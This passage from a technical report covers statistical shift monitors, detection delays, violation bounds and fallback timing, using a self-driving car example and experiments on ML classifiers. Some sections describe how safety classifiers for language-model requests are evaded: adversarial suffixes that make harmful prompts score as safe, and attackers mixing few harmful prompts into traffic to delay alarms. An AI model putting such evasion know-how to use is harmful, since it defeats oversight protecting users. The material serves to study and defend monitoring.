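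Correlation between frames also lengthens the deadline. For the correlated scores in the earlier CUSUM example, the standard deviation of a long sum is about 1.7 times as large as it would be for independent scores. The threshold must rise accordingly, and the 1% deadline grows to about 150 steps.

### The best monitor for a given deadline

Moustakides (2014), in *Multiple optimality properties of the Shewhart test*, adapts the classical criteria to deadlines. For a given mean time to false alarm, the monitor should maximise the worst-case probability of an alarm within m steps of the onset, rather than minimise the worst-case mean delay. He solves the problem for m = 1, where only an alarm at the onset counts. The best monitor under both Lorden's and Pollak's versions of the criterion is the Shewhart test, which raises an alarm if the likelihood ratio of the current score exceeds a fixed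 threshold. Older scores don't help because they all come from before the onset.

With a mean time to false alarm of one million steps, the Shewhart test has a 0.009% chance of detecting the running example's shift at the first step, which is the highest any monitor can achieve. But its chance of detecting the shift within 60 steps is only 0.5%, compared with more than 99% for CUSUM. The Shewhart test is useful for very large shifts. In Moustakides's example, where a Gaussian mean jumps by 6.2 standard deviations and false alarms come every 1,000 steps on average, the test's mean delay is 1.001 steps.

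For longer deadlines, Tajer and Heydari's *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection* (September 2026) gives the exact optimum for an average, not for a worst case. Its criterion, the survival-weighted average success probability, averages over all possible onsets the probability that the alarm comes within the deadline, given that no false alarm came first. Each onset's weight is the probability that the monitor is still running at that step if no shift occurs. The optimal monitor maximises this average among all monitors with at least the required mean time to false alarm.

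For each of the last m steps at which the shift could have begun, the monitor calculates the likelihood ratio of the scores since that step. It adds these m ratios together because an alarm now would be in time for a shift that began at any of those steps. It then compares the total with a threshold that depends on the most recent scores. Strong evidence from the current step will still count at the next one, so the monitor has to compare raising an alarm now with waiting for one more score.

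For deadlines of two or more steps, Tajer and Heydari do not claim that this monitor is optimal under Lorden's or Pollak's criterion. For a single shift, they prove only that a monitor's worst-case success probability can't exceed its average. An earlier conference version claimed worst-case optimality. The difference between worst-case and average performance is important for a car that can cause its own shifts.

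They do prove a worst-case result for long deadlines. If the deadline exceeds log γ / D by a fixed percentage, a simpler version with a constant threshold succeeds with a probability that approaches 100% as γ grows, even after the worst history. In the running example, log γ / D is 27.6 steps.

The exact rule is practical only for very short deadlines. Its threshold depends on the last m − 1 likelihood ratios, so with 100 grid points for each, a ten-step deadline would need a table of 10¹⁸ entries. The gain is also often small. In simulations of the running example's shift, with a two-step deadline and a mean time to false alarm of about 100 steps, the optimal monitor met the deadline in 19.2% of cases at the worst of five onsets, compared with 17.6% for Shewhart and 9.9% for CUSUM.

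When each step can provide only limited evidence, CUSUM may be unable to meet a short deadline. Tajer and Heydari simulated a shift in which no single likelihood ratio could exceed 5. Starting from zero, CUSUM's total could reach at most 3.2 in two steps, so with any higher threshold it could never meet a two-step deadline for an early shift. The violation monitor in the earlier example has the same limitation. It needs at least nine violations to reach its threshold from zero, so it can't meet an eight-step deadline even if the camera fails completely.

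### When the deadline is random

A deadline can also be random. Tartakovsky, Berenkov and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Sequential Detection of Signals with Unknown Appearance and Disappearance Points*, consider one that expires with the same probability ρ at each step, and find a monitor that is optimal even after the worst history. This monitor is CUSUM with |log(1 − ρ)| (0.05 for ρ = 5%) subtracted from each log-likelihood ratio.

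This model fits a system in which the first violation is fatal. If each exposed step has a 5% chance of a violation, independently of the scores, the time until the first violation has the distribution assumed in this model. The modified CUSUM then maximises the probability that the fallback takes over before any violation happens.

In simulations, the ordinary CUSUM performed almost as well as the optimal rule. The moving average was close behind when deadlines were short but did worse when they were long. For a shift of two standard deviations and an average deadline of 20 steps, the optimal rule met the deadline 78% of the time and the moving average 60%, with the probability of a false alarm in any 80 steps limited to 0.1%. When every deadline had the same known length, the moving average did better instead.

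### Time to alert in satellite navigation

In satellite navigation, official standards specify the deadline. A receiver can calculate a badly wrong position, for instance because a signal has bounced off a building, and the pilot or driver needs a warning before relying on it. Tartakovsky and colleagues write that performance standards for aircraft navigation set the time to alert, the worst-case probability of a missed detection and the worst-case probability of a false alarm during a given period. In this report's terms, these are the deadline, δD and a limit on false alarms.

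Egea-Roca and colleagues define integrity risk as the probability that a threat is present and no alarm comes within the time to alert. They set it equal to the probability of a late alarm once a threat has appeared. This is cautious, because many journeys involve no threat.

The receiver also has to check whether it can guarantee a timely warning. It sets its threshold from the permitted false-alarm probability, then calculates an upper bound on the probability of a late alarm. If this bound exceeds the permitted integrity risk, the receiver can't make the guarantee, and the monitor counts as unavailable. A loose bound can therefore make a monitor unavailable even when the actual probability of a late alarm is within the limit.

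Egea-Roca and colleagues give an example in which reflected signals reduce the measured signal strength. The receiver takes one measurement a second, the time to alert is six seconds, and the false-alarm probability per minute and the integrity risk are each limited to 1%. The moving average has a proved integrity risk of 0.10% and the bound for CUSUM is 1.33%, so only the moving average is available.

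The calculation also depends on the size of the disturbance the receiver has to detect. That size isn't known in advance, so the calculation uses the smallest disturbance that would cause an unacceptable error. In a second example, this disturbance is an error of 14.65 metres in the measured distance to a satellite. Its risk is 1.7%, above the 1% limit, so the monitor is unavailable. The disturbance that actually occurs is larger and has a risk of only 0.27%.

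## Delays and losses measured in monitoring experiments

In recent experiments with monitors, average delays ranged from about 25 steps to more than 1,000. These figures are hard to compare because one step may be a single image, a single prompt or a batch of 16 questions. Most experimenters reported the delay but not the violations during it, so readers have to estimate them by multiplying the delay by the rise in the violation rate.

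### Monitoring observed errors

The most direct signal is the system's own record of errors, which requires knowing the true answer after each decision. Timans and colleagues tested monitors that use this record on a classifier trained on ordinary photographs, which had to flag pictures of house numbers as outliers. The share of outliers rose by 5 percentage points every 200 steps. They ran a separate monitor for each of about 100 flagging thresholds, and each monitor was meant to raise an alarm once the expected error rate exceeded 10%.

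The simplest rule raises an alarm when the average error over a recent window exceeds 10%. The alternative is a betting test like Kuang and Xia's, but with bets on errors instead of ranks. After each step, the test multiplies its money by 1 + λ(z − 0.1), where z is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and the stake λ depends only on earlier errors. At the largest stake allowed in the experiment, λ = 5, an error multiplies the money by 5.5 and a correct decision halves it. The test starts with one unit of money and raises an alarm when the total reaches 10, which keeps the false-alarm probability to at most 10%.

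The table gives mean delays in steps, with their standard deviations, from the point where the expected error rate passed 10%.

| Data | Window | Average-error rule | Settings with too many false alarms | Betting test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outliers | 50 | 77 ± 83 | 71% | 349 ± 123 |
| Outliers | 200 | 180 ± 84 | 4% | 355 ± 110 |
| Satellite images | 365 | 137 ± 121 | 3% | 239 ± 280 |
| Ship turbine | 50 | 146 ± 297 | 9% | 394 ± 514 |

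The fourth column applies to the average-error rule. The betting test stayed within its 10% false-alarm limit at every setting. In the last two rows, an error means that a prediction region did not contain the true value. The satellite classifier was trained to identify land use in images from 2002 to 2012 and tested on images from the following five years. The turbine model estimated the wear of a slowly deteriorating compressor.

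The 77-step average understates the delay because Timans and colleagues counted early alarms as negative delays. With no shift at all, the same rule had a mean "delay" of −102 steps. The second row is a fairer comparison because few settings there had too many false alarms, and the guarantee still roughly doubled the delay.

More labels per step also speed up detection. With 50 labelled images per step and a 50-step window, the betting test needed 131 steps instead of 349, but it used about 6,500 labels instead of 349.

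When every image became an outlier almost at the start, the betting test took about 90 steps to detect the shift. Most of this delay was a waiting period, because the monitors could not raise an alarm during their first 100 steps. With ten labels per step, the waiting period was ten steps and the delay fell to 28 steps.

### When labels are scarce or late

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) assumes one labelled and 15 unlabelled items per step. A second model predicts the missing labels. The monitor estimates the deployed model's error rate from these predictions, then corrects the estimate by the difference between the errors calculated from the labelled item's true and predicted labels. This correction makes the estimate right on average even if the second model is poor, and the monitor gives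 the predictions less weight when they are unreliable.

Suppose the deployed model makes errors on 30% of items, and a second model guesses whether each answer is wrong. The second model is right on 90% of items, and its mistakes are split evenly between false alarms and missed errors. Under Zhang and colleagues' formulas, giving these guesses the best weight cuts the variance of each step's estimate by more than half. But the correction also lets single estimates fall below 0 or rise above 1, which widens the confidence bound, so the delay shrinks less than the variance.

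In an experiment with increasingly noisy photographs, the average error since the start exceeded its limit at step 600. The new monitor raised an alarm about 160 steps later. A monitor that used only the labelled items took about 200 steps, and one that used no labels never raised an alarm. The permitted false-alarm probability was 25%, which is high for a safety system.

In another experiment, a language model started receiving harder questions at step 200, and its average error passed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500 with a second model's guesses and at about step 530 without them. Even the shorter delay was about 300 steps from the change, during which the model received about 4,800 questions. The alarm came earlier with a better second model, at step 450 with GPT-4.1 compared with step 509 with the weakest one tested.

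Part of this delay occurs because a running average responds slowly. A sudden rise in the error rate had to be 3.5 times the permitted amount for the average to cross its limit after 80 steps.

Both of these groups assume that labels arrive immediately, if they arrive at all. If every label instead arrives L steps late, the monitor has at step t the data that a monitor with immediate labels would have had at step t − L. The detection delay therefore grows by L steps, and expected excess violations rise by L times the increase in the violation rate.

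In the earlier example, a monitor of violations took about 25 steps to detect a rise in the violation rate from 5% to 40%, and 9 excess violations occurred in that time. If the true distances arrive one minute (600 steps) late, the delay grows to about 625 steps and the excess to about 219 violations. If they arrive only after the drive, the monitor can't protect that drive.

Scarce labels, by contrast, multiply the delay. The car that checked one distance in every 100 steps needed 17 checks, or 1,700 steps, to detect the shift. If each result also arrives a minute late, the total is 2,300 steps.

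Labels that arrive at different speeds can also break the false-alarm guarantee. Users may report wrong answers within minutes, while right ones may go unconfirmed for days. The first labels then make the error rate look too high. Waiting for the slowest label avoids this bias but delays detection by however long that label takes to arrive.

Zhang and colleagues tested a stream with labels at only some of the steps. Their monitor filled the gaps with estimates from unlabelled data and raised its alarm before the monitor that used labels alone. The estimates depend on an assumption about how well a substitute signal tracks errors, so this version lacks the original monitor's assumption-free guarantee.

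### Monitoring inputs and scores

A monitor that tracks the inputs or the model's scores needs no labels during operation. In *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) compare each new score with a fixed set of reference scores and bet on whether it will be unusually high or low. Older betting monitors ranked each new score among all scores so far, so after a shift, the shifted scores joined the comparison group and made later ones look normal.

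An earlier method by Shaer and colleagues already used a fixed reference set, and it made a small deduction from every bet to allow for errors in the reference data. But it reacts slowly when a shift follows a long run of normal scores. Liu and colleagues tested it on the running example's shift, with 1,000 reference scores. The median delay was 24 steps when the shift came at the start and 216 steps when it came after 4,000 normal scores.

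The new method divides its starting money among bettors that start at different steps, much as separate tests shared a false-alarm budget earlier. A bettor that starts just after the shift has lost nothing before it. With 4,000 normal scores before the shift, the new method detected 90% of shifts within 72 steps, while the earlier method needed 245. Both methods limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm to about 5%. CUSUM, which has the advantage of being given both distributions, raised 88% of its alarms within 40 steps.

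These measured delays are far shorter than the theory guarantees. With 95% confidence in the reference data, Liu and colleagues' bound on the mean delay in this case is about 16,000 steps.

The results were similar for real images. After 8,000 clean pictures, the stream switched to heavily damaged ones from ImageNet-C, and the monitors tracked a classifier's uncertainty about each picture. The median delay was 51 pictures for the new method and 245 for the earlier one. Correia and Louizos found a coverage loss of about 60 percentage points at this level of damage. If this classifier lost as much, the two delays would correspond to roughly 31 and 147 excess violations. The comparison is rough because the classifiers differ and a median is not a mean.

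*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) studied four classifiers that flag harmful requests to language models. Each stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones. The monitor measured the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the latest 100 or 200 scores and the same number from the start of the stream. Leong set the alarm threshold so that the monitor raised a false alarm in about 3% of 50 simulated streams without a shift.

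The monitor eventually raised an alarm on all 800 streams. For 68 streams, the alarm came before the shift, and for 45, the monitor also raised an alarm on a matching stream with no shift. Leong excluded these two groups, which overlap slightly, and counted the remaining 694 streams (86.8%) as valid detections. The mean delay was 39.7 prompts with the shorter window and 45.6 with the longer one.

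The delay depended heavily on the combination of classifier and shift. Detecting a switch to paraphrased harmful requests took 28 prompts with DeBERTa, a fairly small text classifier, and 86 with ShieldGemma, a much larger language model. For harmful requests with machine-optimised suffixes, detection took longer with DeBERTa (37 prompts) than with ShieldGemma (28). The longest mean delay was 94 prompts, for the classifier Llama Guard and requests in Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. A delay measured on one classifier may therefore be a poor estimate for another.

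### Violations before and after the alarm

Leong also measured how often prediction sets contained the correct label, with a target of 90%. After an alarm, the system reweighted its old calibration data to resemble the new prompts. The table gives violation rates for two of the shifts, before and after reweighting.

| Classifier | No shift | Paraphrases | Public jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
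| DeBERTa | 9% | 60.5% → 21.5% | 17.5% → 1.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 12% | 63.5% → 63% | 21% → 19% |
| Llama Guard | 11% | 82.5% → 81% | 46% → 44% |
| ShieldGemma | 8.5% | 81% → 80.5% | 31% → 23.5% |

These rates and the mean delays give an estimate of the number of excess violations. For paraphrases, DeBERTa's delay of 28 prompts adds about 15 excess violations, and ShieldGemma's delay of 86 adds about 62. The ShieldGemma stream then has about 214 prompts left. Because the response to the detected shift fails and the violation rate is still 80.5%, those prompts add about 154 more excess violations, over twice as many as the delay.

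The reweighting failed because of how the system estimated the weights. It trained a simple classifier to distinguish old prompts from new ones, using the hundreds or thousands of numbers that each safety classifier produces to represent a prompt. With so many numbers and so few prompts, the simple classifier could separate the two groups perfectly, so every old example received the same minimum weight, which is almost the same as no reweighting. Compressing the representation to 32 numbers raised coverage on jailbreak prompts from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. Leong did not test whether compression improves coverage under other shifts.

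Some of these violations may not have led to wrong decisions. The system abstains when its prediction set is empty or contains both labels, but an empty set still counts as a violation. Leong did not measure how often sets were empty. The shift was also extreme, since the calibration examples were all harmless and the shifted ones all harmful.

A system can also respond to an alarm by abstaining more often. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that choose from a fixed list of options. The model answers only if its estimated risk of error is below a threshold, and after an alarm the threshold can only become stricter. The aim is to keep the error rate among answered items at or below 10%. With a risk score learned from several uncertainty signals, the error rate exceeded this limit in 3 to 5 of 27 tests on shifted data. With a method that used conformal prediction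 sets and answered only when one option remained, it did so in 9 to 14. Choosing the threshold according to how far an input lay from familiar data changed little, so the improvement came mainly from the risk score. Saeed and colleagues state that no guarantee is possible for unseen shifts.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that adapts first and raises an alarm only if adaptation fails. The example is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from a patient's age. One betting test monitors only the patients' ages. When it detects a change, the system starts reweighting its calibration data. Another test checks whether the actual diagnoses still fit the reweighted predictions, and raises the alarm if they don't.

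In simulations, an influx of young patients caused no alarm, because the model already predicted well for them. Alarms did occur when patients were much older than those in the training data, and when a new microbe appeared that was especially dangerous to children. In the microbe case, patients' ages had not changed, so the monitor could attribute the alarm to a changed relation between age and illness. This design avoids alarms for harmless shifts, but the test that decides whether to raise an alarm needs diagnoses, so any wait for them adds to the delay. The weights may also have to come from the kind of estimate that failed in Leong's experiments.

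### What each signal can miss

| Signal | Labels during operation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Observed errors | for every monitored decision | late or missing labels |
| Errors estimated with a second model | a few | little gain if the second model is poor |
| Inputs, scores or confidence | none | harm that leaves the signal unchanged |
| Frequencies of predicted answers | none | errors that leave the frequencies unchanged |

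Leong's work shows that a monitor can miss a harmful shift when the scores it tracks do not reflect the harm. An attack had optimised the endings of 22 harmful prompts until DeBERTa rated them as safe. Their scores looked like those of harmless prompts, so a monitor of DeBERTa's scores detected the shift in only 2 of 40 runs. Llama Guard, which the attack had not targeted, rated most of the same prompts as harmful, and a monitor of its scores raised an alarm in 14 of 40 runs. With only 22 distinct prompts, these results are weak evidence about detection rates in general, but they do show that a second model can detect harm that the first one misses.

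A change in the mix of correct answers can be just as hard to detect. Suppose a news classifier suddenly receives mostly sports articles. Each article looks normal, and the classifier is as confident as before. Saeed and colleagues tested monitors on such shifts, setting each one to raise a false alarm in at most 5% of streams without a shift. Monitors of confidence and of the model's internal representation missed the shifts. A test that compared how often each answer appeared in the model's last 50 with its usual frequency detected 95 to 99% of the shifts.

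Monitors of inputs and scores can also raise false alarms when harmless inputs become more varied. Leong calibrated a monitor on one source of harmless prompts, then ran it on a mixture that included general conversation, programming and creative writing. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on the mixture would raise the alarm threshold, which would reduce false alarms but lengthen the detection delay.

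### How well the measurements predict deployment

None of these papers directly counts the violations between the onset of the shift and the alarm. Leong comes closest, reporting both the delay and the violation rate. The papers also summarize delays differently. Liu and colleagues report medians over runs without a false alarm, while Leong averages only valid detections. The expected number of violations depends on the mean delay, because a few very long delays can cause most of the violations while barely changing the median.

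The delays vary widely around their means. For the satellite images, the betting test's delay has a mean of 239 steps and a standard deviation of 280. Given these figures, Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's, guarantees only that at least 90% of alarms come within about 1,080 steps, more than half of the 2,000-step stream. Some of this spread reflects differences between threshold settings, so the delays for any single setting may vary less.

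Most of the shifts were artificial and abrupt, which makes them easier to detect. Leong's streams change from entirely harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones in a single step, whereas a more realistic attacker might mix a few harmful prompts into normal traffic. When Leong simulated this, CUSUM took 88 steps to detect a mixture with 12% shifted prompts and about 930 steps to detect one with 4%. The weaker attack therefore got more shifted prompts through before the alarm, about 37 compared with 11. Real delays may be longer, because the simulation started the detector exactly when the shift began.

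The changes in the satellite and turbine data were not designed for the test, although the satellite stream compresses each year's changes into a jump every 365 steps. The turbine deteriorates gradually. With a 50-step window, the betting test detected the deterioration a mean of 394 steps after the error rate passed its limit. When the test used the whole history, the mean delay rose to 1,416 steps because the long healthy period diluted the evidence.

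## Combining detection, switching and fallback into one probability bound

Engineers need to know the probability of a violation, meaning that the car leaves its safe set at some point in a run. This can happen in four ways. By the union bound, the probability of a violation is at most the sum of the probabilities of these four ways, however they are related.

Suppose the probability of leaving the safe set is at most one in a million per step on dry roads. From the onset of the shift, it is at most one in a thousand per step, whatever happened before. The fallback fails in at most 0.5% of takeovers, and the monitor is the CUSUM from the running example.

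| What goes wrong | Bound | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Violation before the onset | steps in the run × nominal rate | 10,000 × 0.000001 = 0.010 |
| Violation between onset and alarm | mean delay × shifted rate | 28 × 0.001 = 0.028 |
| Failure while switching | switching steps × shifted rate | 0 |
| Failure of the fallback | failure probability per takeover | 0.005 |
| Any violation | sum | 0.043 |

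The first row counts all 10,000 steps because the shift could begin at any of them. The second uses the rate-times-delay bound. The third is zero because the fallback acts from the step after the alarm. If switching took half a second, the car would spend five more steps under the old controller, and the total would rise to 0.048. A false alarm needs no separate row if the fallback stays in control for the rest of the run and its 0.5% bound holds in any weather.

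Without a monitor, a car that violates its safe set at the full shifted rate would almost certainly do so at least once during the run. The probability is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 99.995%, if the shift comes at the first step, and 98% if it comes at step 6,000.

Using the union bound instead of assuming independent failures raises the total only from 0.0425 to 0.043, because the probabilities in the table are small. The difference is larger when failures are more likely. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) uses the invented example of a caregiver robot with three safety layers that work with probabilities of 95%, 90% and 92%. If their failures are independent, all three work with probability 78.7%. The union bound guarantees only 77.0%, but it needs no assumption about how the failures are related.

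Engineers who know a latency but no mean delay can replace the second row. Either a violation happens within the first L exposed steps, or the delay exceeds L steps, so the probability is at most

L × shifted rate + probability of an alarm later than L.

CUSUM's latency exceeds 66 steps with probability at most 1%, which gives 0.066 + 0.010 = 0.076. The total is then 0.091, about twice the earlier figure.

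The latency version gives a tighter bound for a monitor that sometimes misses a shift. Suppose a monitor never reacts to 1% of shifts and otherwise behaves like CUSUM. If the shift comes at the start of the run, the mean delay is about 128 steps, so the mean-delay version gives a bound of 0.128. The latency version gives 0.066 + 0.020 = 0.086, because it counts a missed shift as one certain failure, while the mean-delay version counts the ten violations that a missed shift would cause on average.

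All these probabilities need evidence. A conformal limit of one in a million takes at least 999,999 calibration examples, so a rate that low usually has to come from a physical argument or a very large amount of driving. About 3,000 independent wet steps without a violation are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the shifted violation rate is at most one in a thousand. Showing at the same confidence that the fallback fails in at most 0.5% of takeovers requires 598 takeovers without a failure. These tests establish only average rates, but the second row needs a limit that holds after every history.

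### Making the delay term small

The delay term is the largest in the table. With a mean delay of 28 steps, it falls below 0.001 only if the shifted rate is below one in 28,000 per step, which is only 36 times the nominal rate. The latency version requires a rate below about one in 114,000. If the shifted rate is one in a thousand, no monitor can bring the term below 0.001, because a violation can happen at the onset.

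Improving the normal controller helps more than speeding up the monitor. Halving the shifted rate removes 0.014 from the total. Lowering the alarm threshold enough to achieve the same reduction would cause roughly 1,000 times as many false alarms.

If the scores' mean rises by only 0.5 and the violation rate is the same, this monitor's mean delay increases to 224 steps, which raises the total to 0.239.

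### When the harm comes later

Sometimes the car has enough room that a shift can't cause harm before a deadline, as in the earlier 40-step example. The deadline depends on the car's speed and its distance from the obstacle.

Suppose a broken-down lorry stands 130 metres ahead when the camera stops detecting it. The car drives at 20 metres per second, and the radar-based fallback brakes at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 40 metres to stop. The recovery set contains the states in which the fallback can keep the car safe indefinitely, which at this speed are those with at least 40 metres left. The car leaves the set after 90 metres, or 45 steps of 0.1 seconds. If switching takes five steps, 40 steps remain for detection.

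| Stage | Distance |
|---|---|
| Detection (40 steps) | 80 m |
| Switching (5 steps) | 10 m |
| Braking | 40 m |
| Total | 130 m |

In general, the detection delay plus the switching time must not exceed the shortest time in which the car could leave the recovery set. The definition of the set already allows for the manoeuvre, but engineers who count the time to the collision instead must subtract the time the manoeuvre takes. *Critical-time metric for risk analysis against sharp input anomalies* (2023) takes the second approach. Its "critical time" is the longest period after an anomaly before the system leaves its safe set, here 65 steps, and the paper recommends an estimate that errs on the short side.

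Since no violation can happen within the deadline, the second row of the table becomes the probability of a late alarm. With a deadline of 40 steps, the proved bound on this probability is 16% for CUSUM and 5.8% for the moving average, so the totals are 17.5% and 7.3%. The deadline must be 62 steps to bring the moving average's late-alarm probability below 0.1%. The car would then have to start 174 metres from the lorry instead of 130, or drive at 15.7 metres per second instead of 20.

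If the switching time varies too, the engineers can divide the permitted error between detection and switching. If detection takes more than 40 steps with probability at most 5.8%, and switching takes more than five steps with probability at most 0.1%, then the two together take more than 45 steps with probability at most 5.9%. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026), a framework for monitoring the risks of deployed AI systems, divides the permitted error between late detection and late containment in the same way.

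A fixed schedule can remove the late-alarm term because the switch to the safety controller doesn't depend on an alarm. *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (2017) protects a machine whose controller an attacker may have taken over. The system restarts at planned times, and a safety controller runs after each restart. Before it hands back control, it calculates how soon the next restart must come so that no command from the attacker could make the machine unsafe before then, and so that the safety controller could still bring the machine back to a recovery region afterwards. The drawback is that the machine has to stop normal work regularly.

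A fallback that starts in time can still do damage. *RISK* (2026), an audit method for industrial control systems, classifies a recovery as infeasible if it is never completed or if the limit it was meant to protect is broken between detection and completion, and as unsafe if it breaks a different limit. An emergency stop that saves the car from the lorry but causes a rear-end collision would be unsafe, and the probability of such a stop belongs in the fallback's row.

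### Fault-tolerant time intervals

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road-vehicle electronics, contains a similar time budget. It defines the fault-tolerant time interval as the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event, according to *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues, 2024). An adapted definition in *Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems* (2020) adds the condition that no protective mechanism acts in the meantime. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) divides the response into detecting the fault and entering a safe state, which together must take less time than the interval.

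For the car and the lorry, the result depends on what counts as the hazardous event and as the safe state.

| Hazardous event | Safe state | Steps left for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | standstill | 20 |
| Collision becomes unavoidable | braking has begun | 40 |
| Collision | braking has begun | 60 |

The first choice is stricter than necessary, because it compares the stopping time with the time to impact at full speed, and a braking car travels less far in the same time. With the last choice, the car brakes far too late, because 60 steps of detection and five of switching pass before it starts to brake, and by then it has reached the lorry.

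These choices are partly a matter of judgement. *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) notes that ISO 26262 requires engineers to identify and divide the interval but offers very little guidance on how. Jones and colleagues write that engineers can record the time of a fault exactly but judge the start of the hazardous event subjectively. They propose a hazard score from 0 to 100, based on factors such as distance, relative speed and visibility. Engineers inject faults in tests, measure the time until the score passes a chosen threshold, and take the shortest time as the interval.

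The intervals can be far too short for a statistical monitor. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (Schmid, Schraufstetter and colleagues, 2021) studies a BMW system that must activate a working fallback within 200 milliseconds, which is two steps in the running example. CUSUM's mean delay of 28 steps would fit within that limit only at 140 images per second, and images taken so close together would be far from independent. Electronics can detect a dead control unit in that time, but a gradual loss of image quality takes longer to detect.

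ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics and excludes their nominal performance, so rain on a working camera is strictly outside its scope. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but not well enough. The time budget carries over to such cases only by analogy.

### Certificates with expiry times

A related method attaches a remaining lifetime to each safety certificate. Malik (2026), in *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control*, starts with a margin h, such as the number of metres by which the gap to the car ahead exceeds a safe minimum. If the margin can shrink no faster than r(s) when its value is s, the certificate remains valid for at least

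∫₀ʰ ds / r(s).

In Malik's example, the gap can close with a relative acceleration of at most 8 metres per second squared, and the closing speed is at most 4 metres per second when the margin runs out. For a margin of h metres, the integral is then (√(16 + 16h) − 4) / 8 seconds, so a margin of 3 metres lasts at least half a second and one of 24 metres lasts at least two seconds.

The car's software requests a new control command when the remaining lifetime falls to the computing time plus two sampling intervals. It switches to the fallback when at most one interval is left. In simulations, this rule prevented all violations, while two rules that considered only the current gap led to a violation in every setting tested. Predicting the cars' motion at each check was equally safe, but took 121 microseconds per check instead of 2.

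The lifetime at the last reliable measurement before a shift could set the time allowed for detection and switching. For the 4.5 seconds in the lorry example, Malik's formula requires a margin of 99 metres. His cars can't exceed 20 metres per second, and applying the same limit to the closing speed reduces the margin to 74 metres.

But Malik's proof assumes that the switch to the fallback is instantaneous. With a sampling interval of 50 milliseconds, the switch begins when the certificate has at most 50 milliseconds left. If the switch takes 200 milliseconds, the certificate can expire at least 150 milliseconds before the fallback has control. Engineers can fix this by starting the switch when the certificate's remaining lifetime falls to one sampling interval plus the switching time. They also have to verify in advance that every state in which the fallback might take over lies within the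 fallback's own safe region.

A perception shift could invalidate the certificate in two further ways. Malik allows for a measurement error of half a metre, and a camera in heavy rain may be wrong by more. The formula also assumes that the controller keeps the closing speed within a limit that depends on the gap, and a controller given wrong distances may not do so. The guarantee is deterministic, and Malik leaves probabilistic versions to future work.

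### A fallback that needs the same sensor

The sum is valid only if every row is, and the fallback's row is easy to get wrong. Its 0.5% must be the probability that the fallback fails under the conditions in which it takes over after a real shift. Suppose engineers run 6% of their takeover tests in heavy rain and the rest on dry roads. If the fallback fails in 5% of the wet tests and 0.2% of the dry ones, its average failure rate is about 0.5%. But the road is always wet after a correct rain alarm, so the row should be 5%, which raises the total from 0.043 to 0.088.

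If the fallback uses the failed camera, it may not work. *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (2023) checks whether a safety controller always returns a vehicle to a safer condition within a set number of time steps. In one pedestrian-crossing scenario, the controller always did so within five steps, but not always within four. When the pedestrian sensor was faulty a third or half of the time, the controller could no longer guarantee recovery.

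ISO 26262 calls this problem dependent failure. According to Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, failures are dependent if the probability that they occur together is not simply the product of their separate probabilities. Schmid and colleagues assume that the BMW fallback works whatever failure triggered it, so the engineers must prevent dependent failures. The system's backup channel has its own sensors and control unit.

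Duplicating a sensor protects against a broken part, but rain can make two cameras fail together. Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, distinguish backups of the same type from backups of a different type, such as a laser scanner alongside the cameras. Different sensors are less likely to share a weakness, but comparing their data is more complex.

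Even a well-designed fallback may be unusable in a particular place. In *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) distinguish the capability a fallback is designed to have from the capability that tests support in a given scene. For example, a plan to pull over fails if something blocks the hard shoulder. They ask engineers to report the fallback's success rate, with a confidence interval, separately for each type of fault and driving condition, along with the times for detection, starting the fallback and reaching a safe condition.

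### A car that causes its own shift

When the controller's actions trigger the shift, the delay row must use Lorden's worst-case average. The time budget may also shrink. In the earlier example, the controller speeds up until the images blur, so the shift comes when the car is moving fast and needs the most room to stop.

At 25 metres per second, the car needs 62.5 metres to stop. With the lorry 130 metres ahead, that leaves 67.5 metres for detection and switching. Switching takes half a second, so 22 steps remain for detection instead of 40. The moving average's bound on a late alarm rises from 5.8% to 52%, even with a window fitted to the new deadline. A budget based on the car's average speed would not account for this increase. The engineers have to use the shortest budget among the states in which a shift can begin, or stop the controller from entering states with too little time left.

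*CPS Engineering* (2021) lists as an open question the general problem of proving that recovery always begins while the system is still sufficiently controllable, or that the exceptions are rare enough.

### False alarms and a risky fallback

Ruchkin and colleagues base one of their measures of monitor error on the principle that false alarms are safe and missed alarms are not. This is reasonable if the fallback is at least as safe as normal driving. In the example, one takeover carries a 0.5% risk, the same as 5,000 steps of normal driving. If the car resumes normal driving after each false alarm, and false alarms occur more than once every 5,000 steps on average, they can add more risk than dry-road driving.

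The four-term sum doesn't discourage false alarms. A monitor that always raises an alarm at step 1 would reduce the bound from 0.043 to about 0.006, so the engineers still need a separate limit on false alarms.

A false alarm can use up a fallback that works only once, such as a reserve battery. If the car then continues normally, a later shift would almost certainly lead to a violation. With a 1% chance of a false alarm per run, this adds at most 0.01 to the total.

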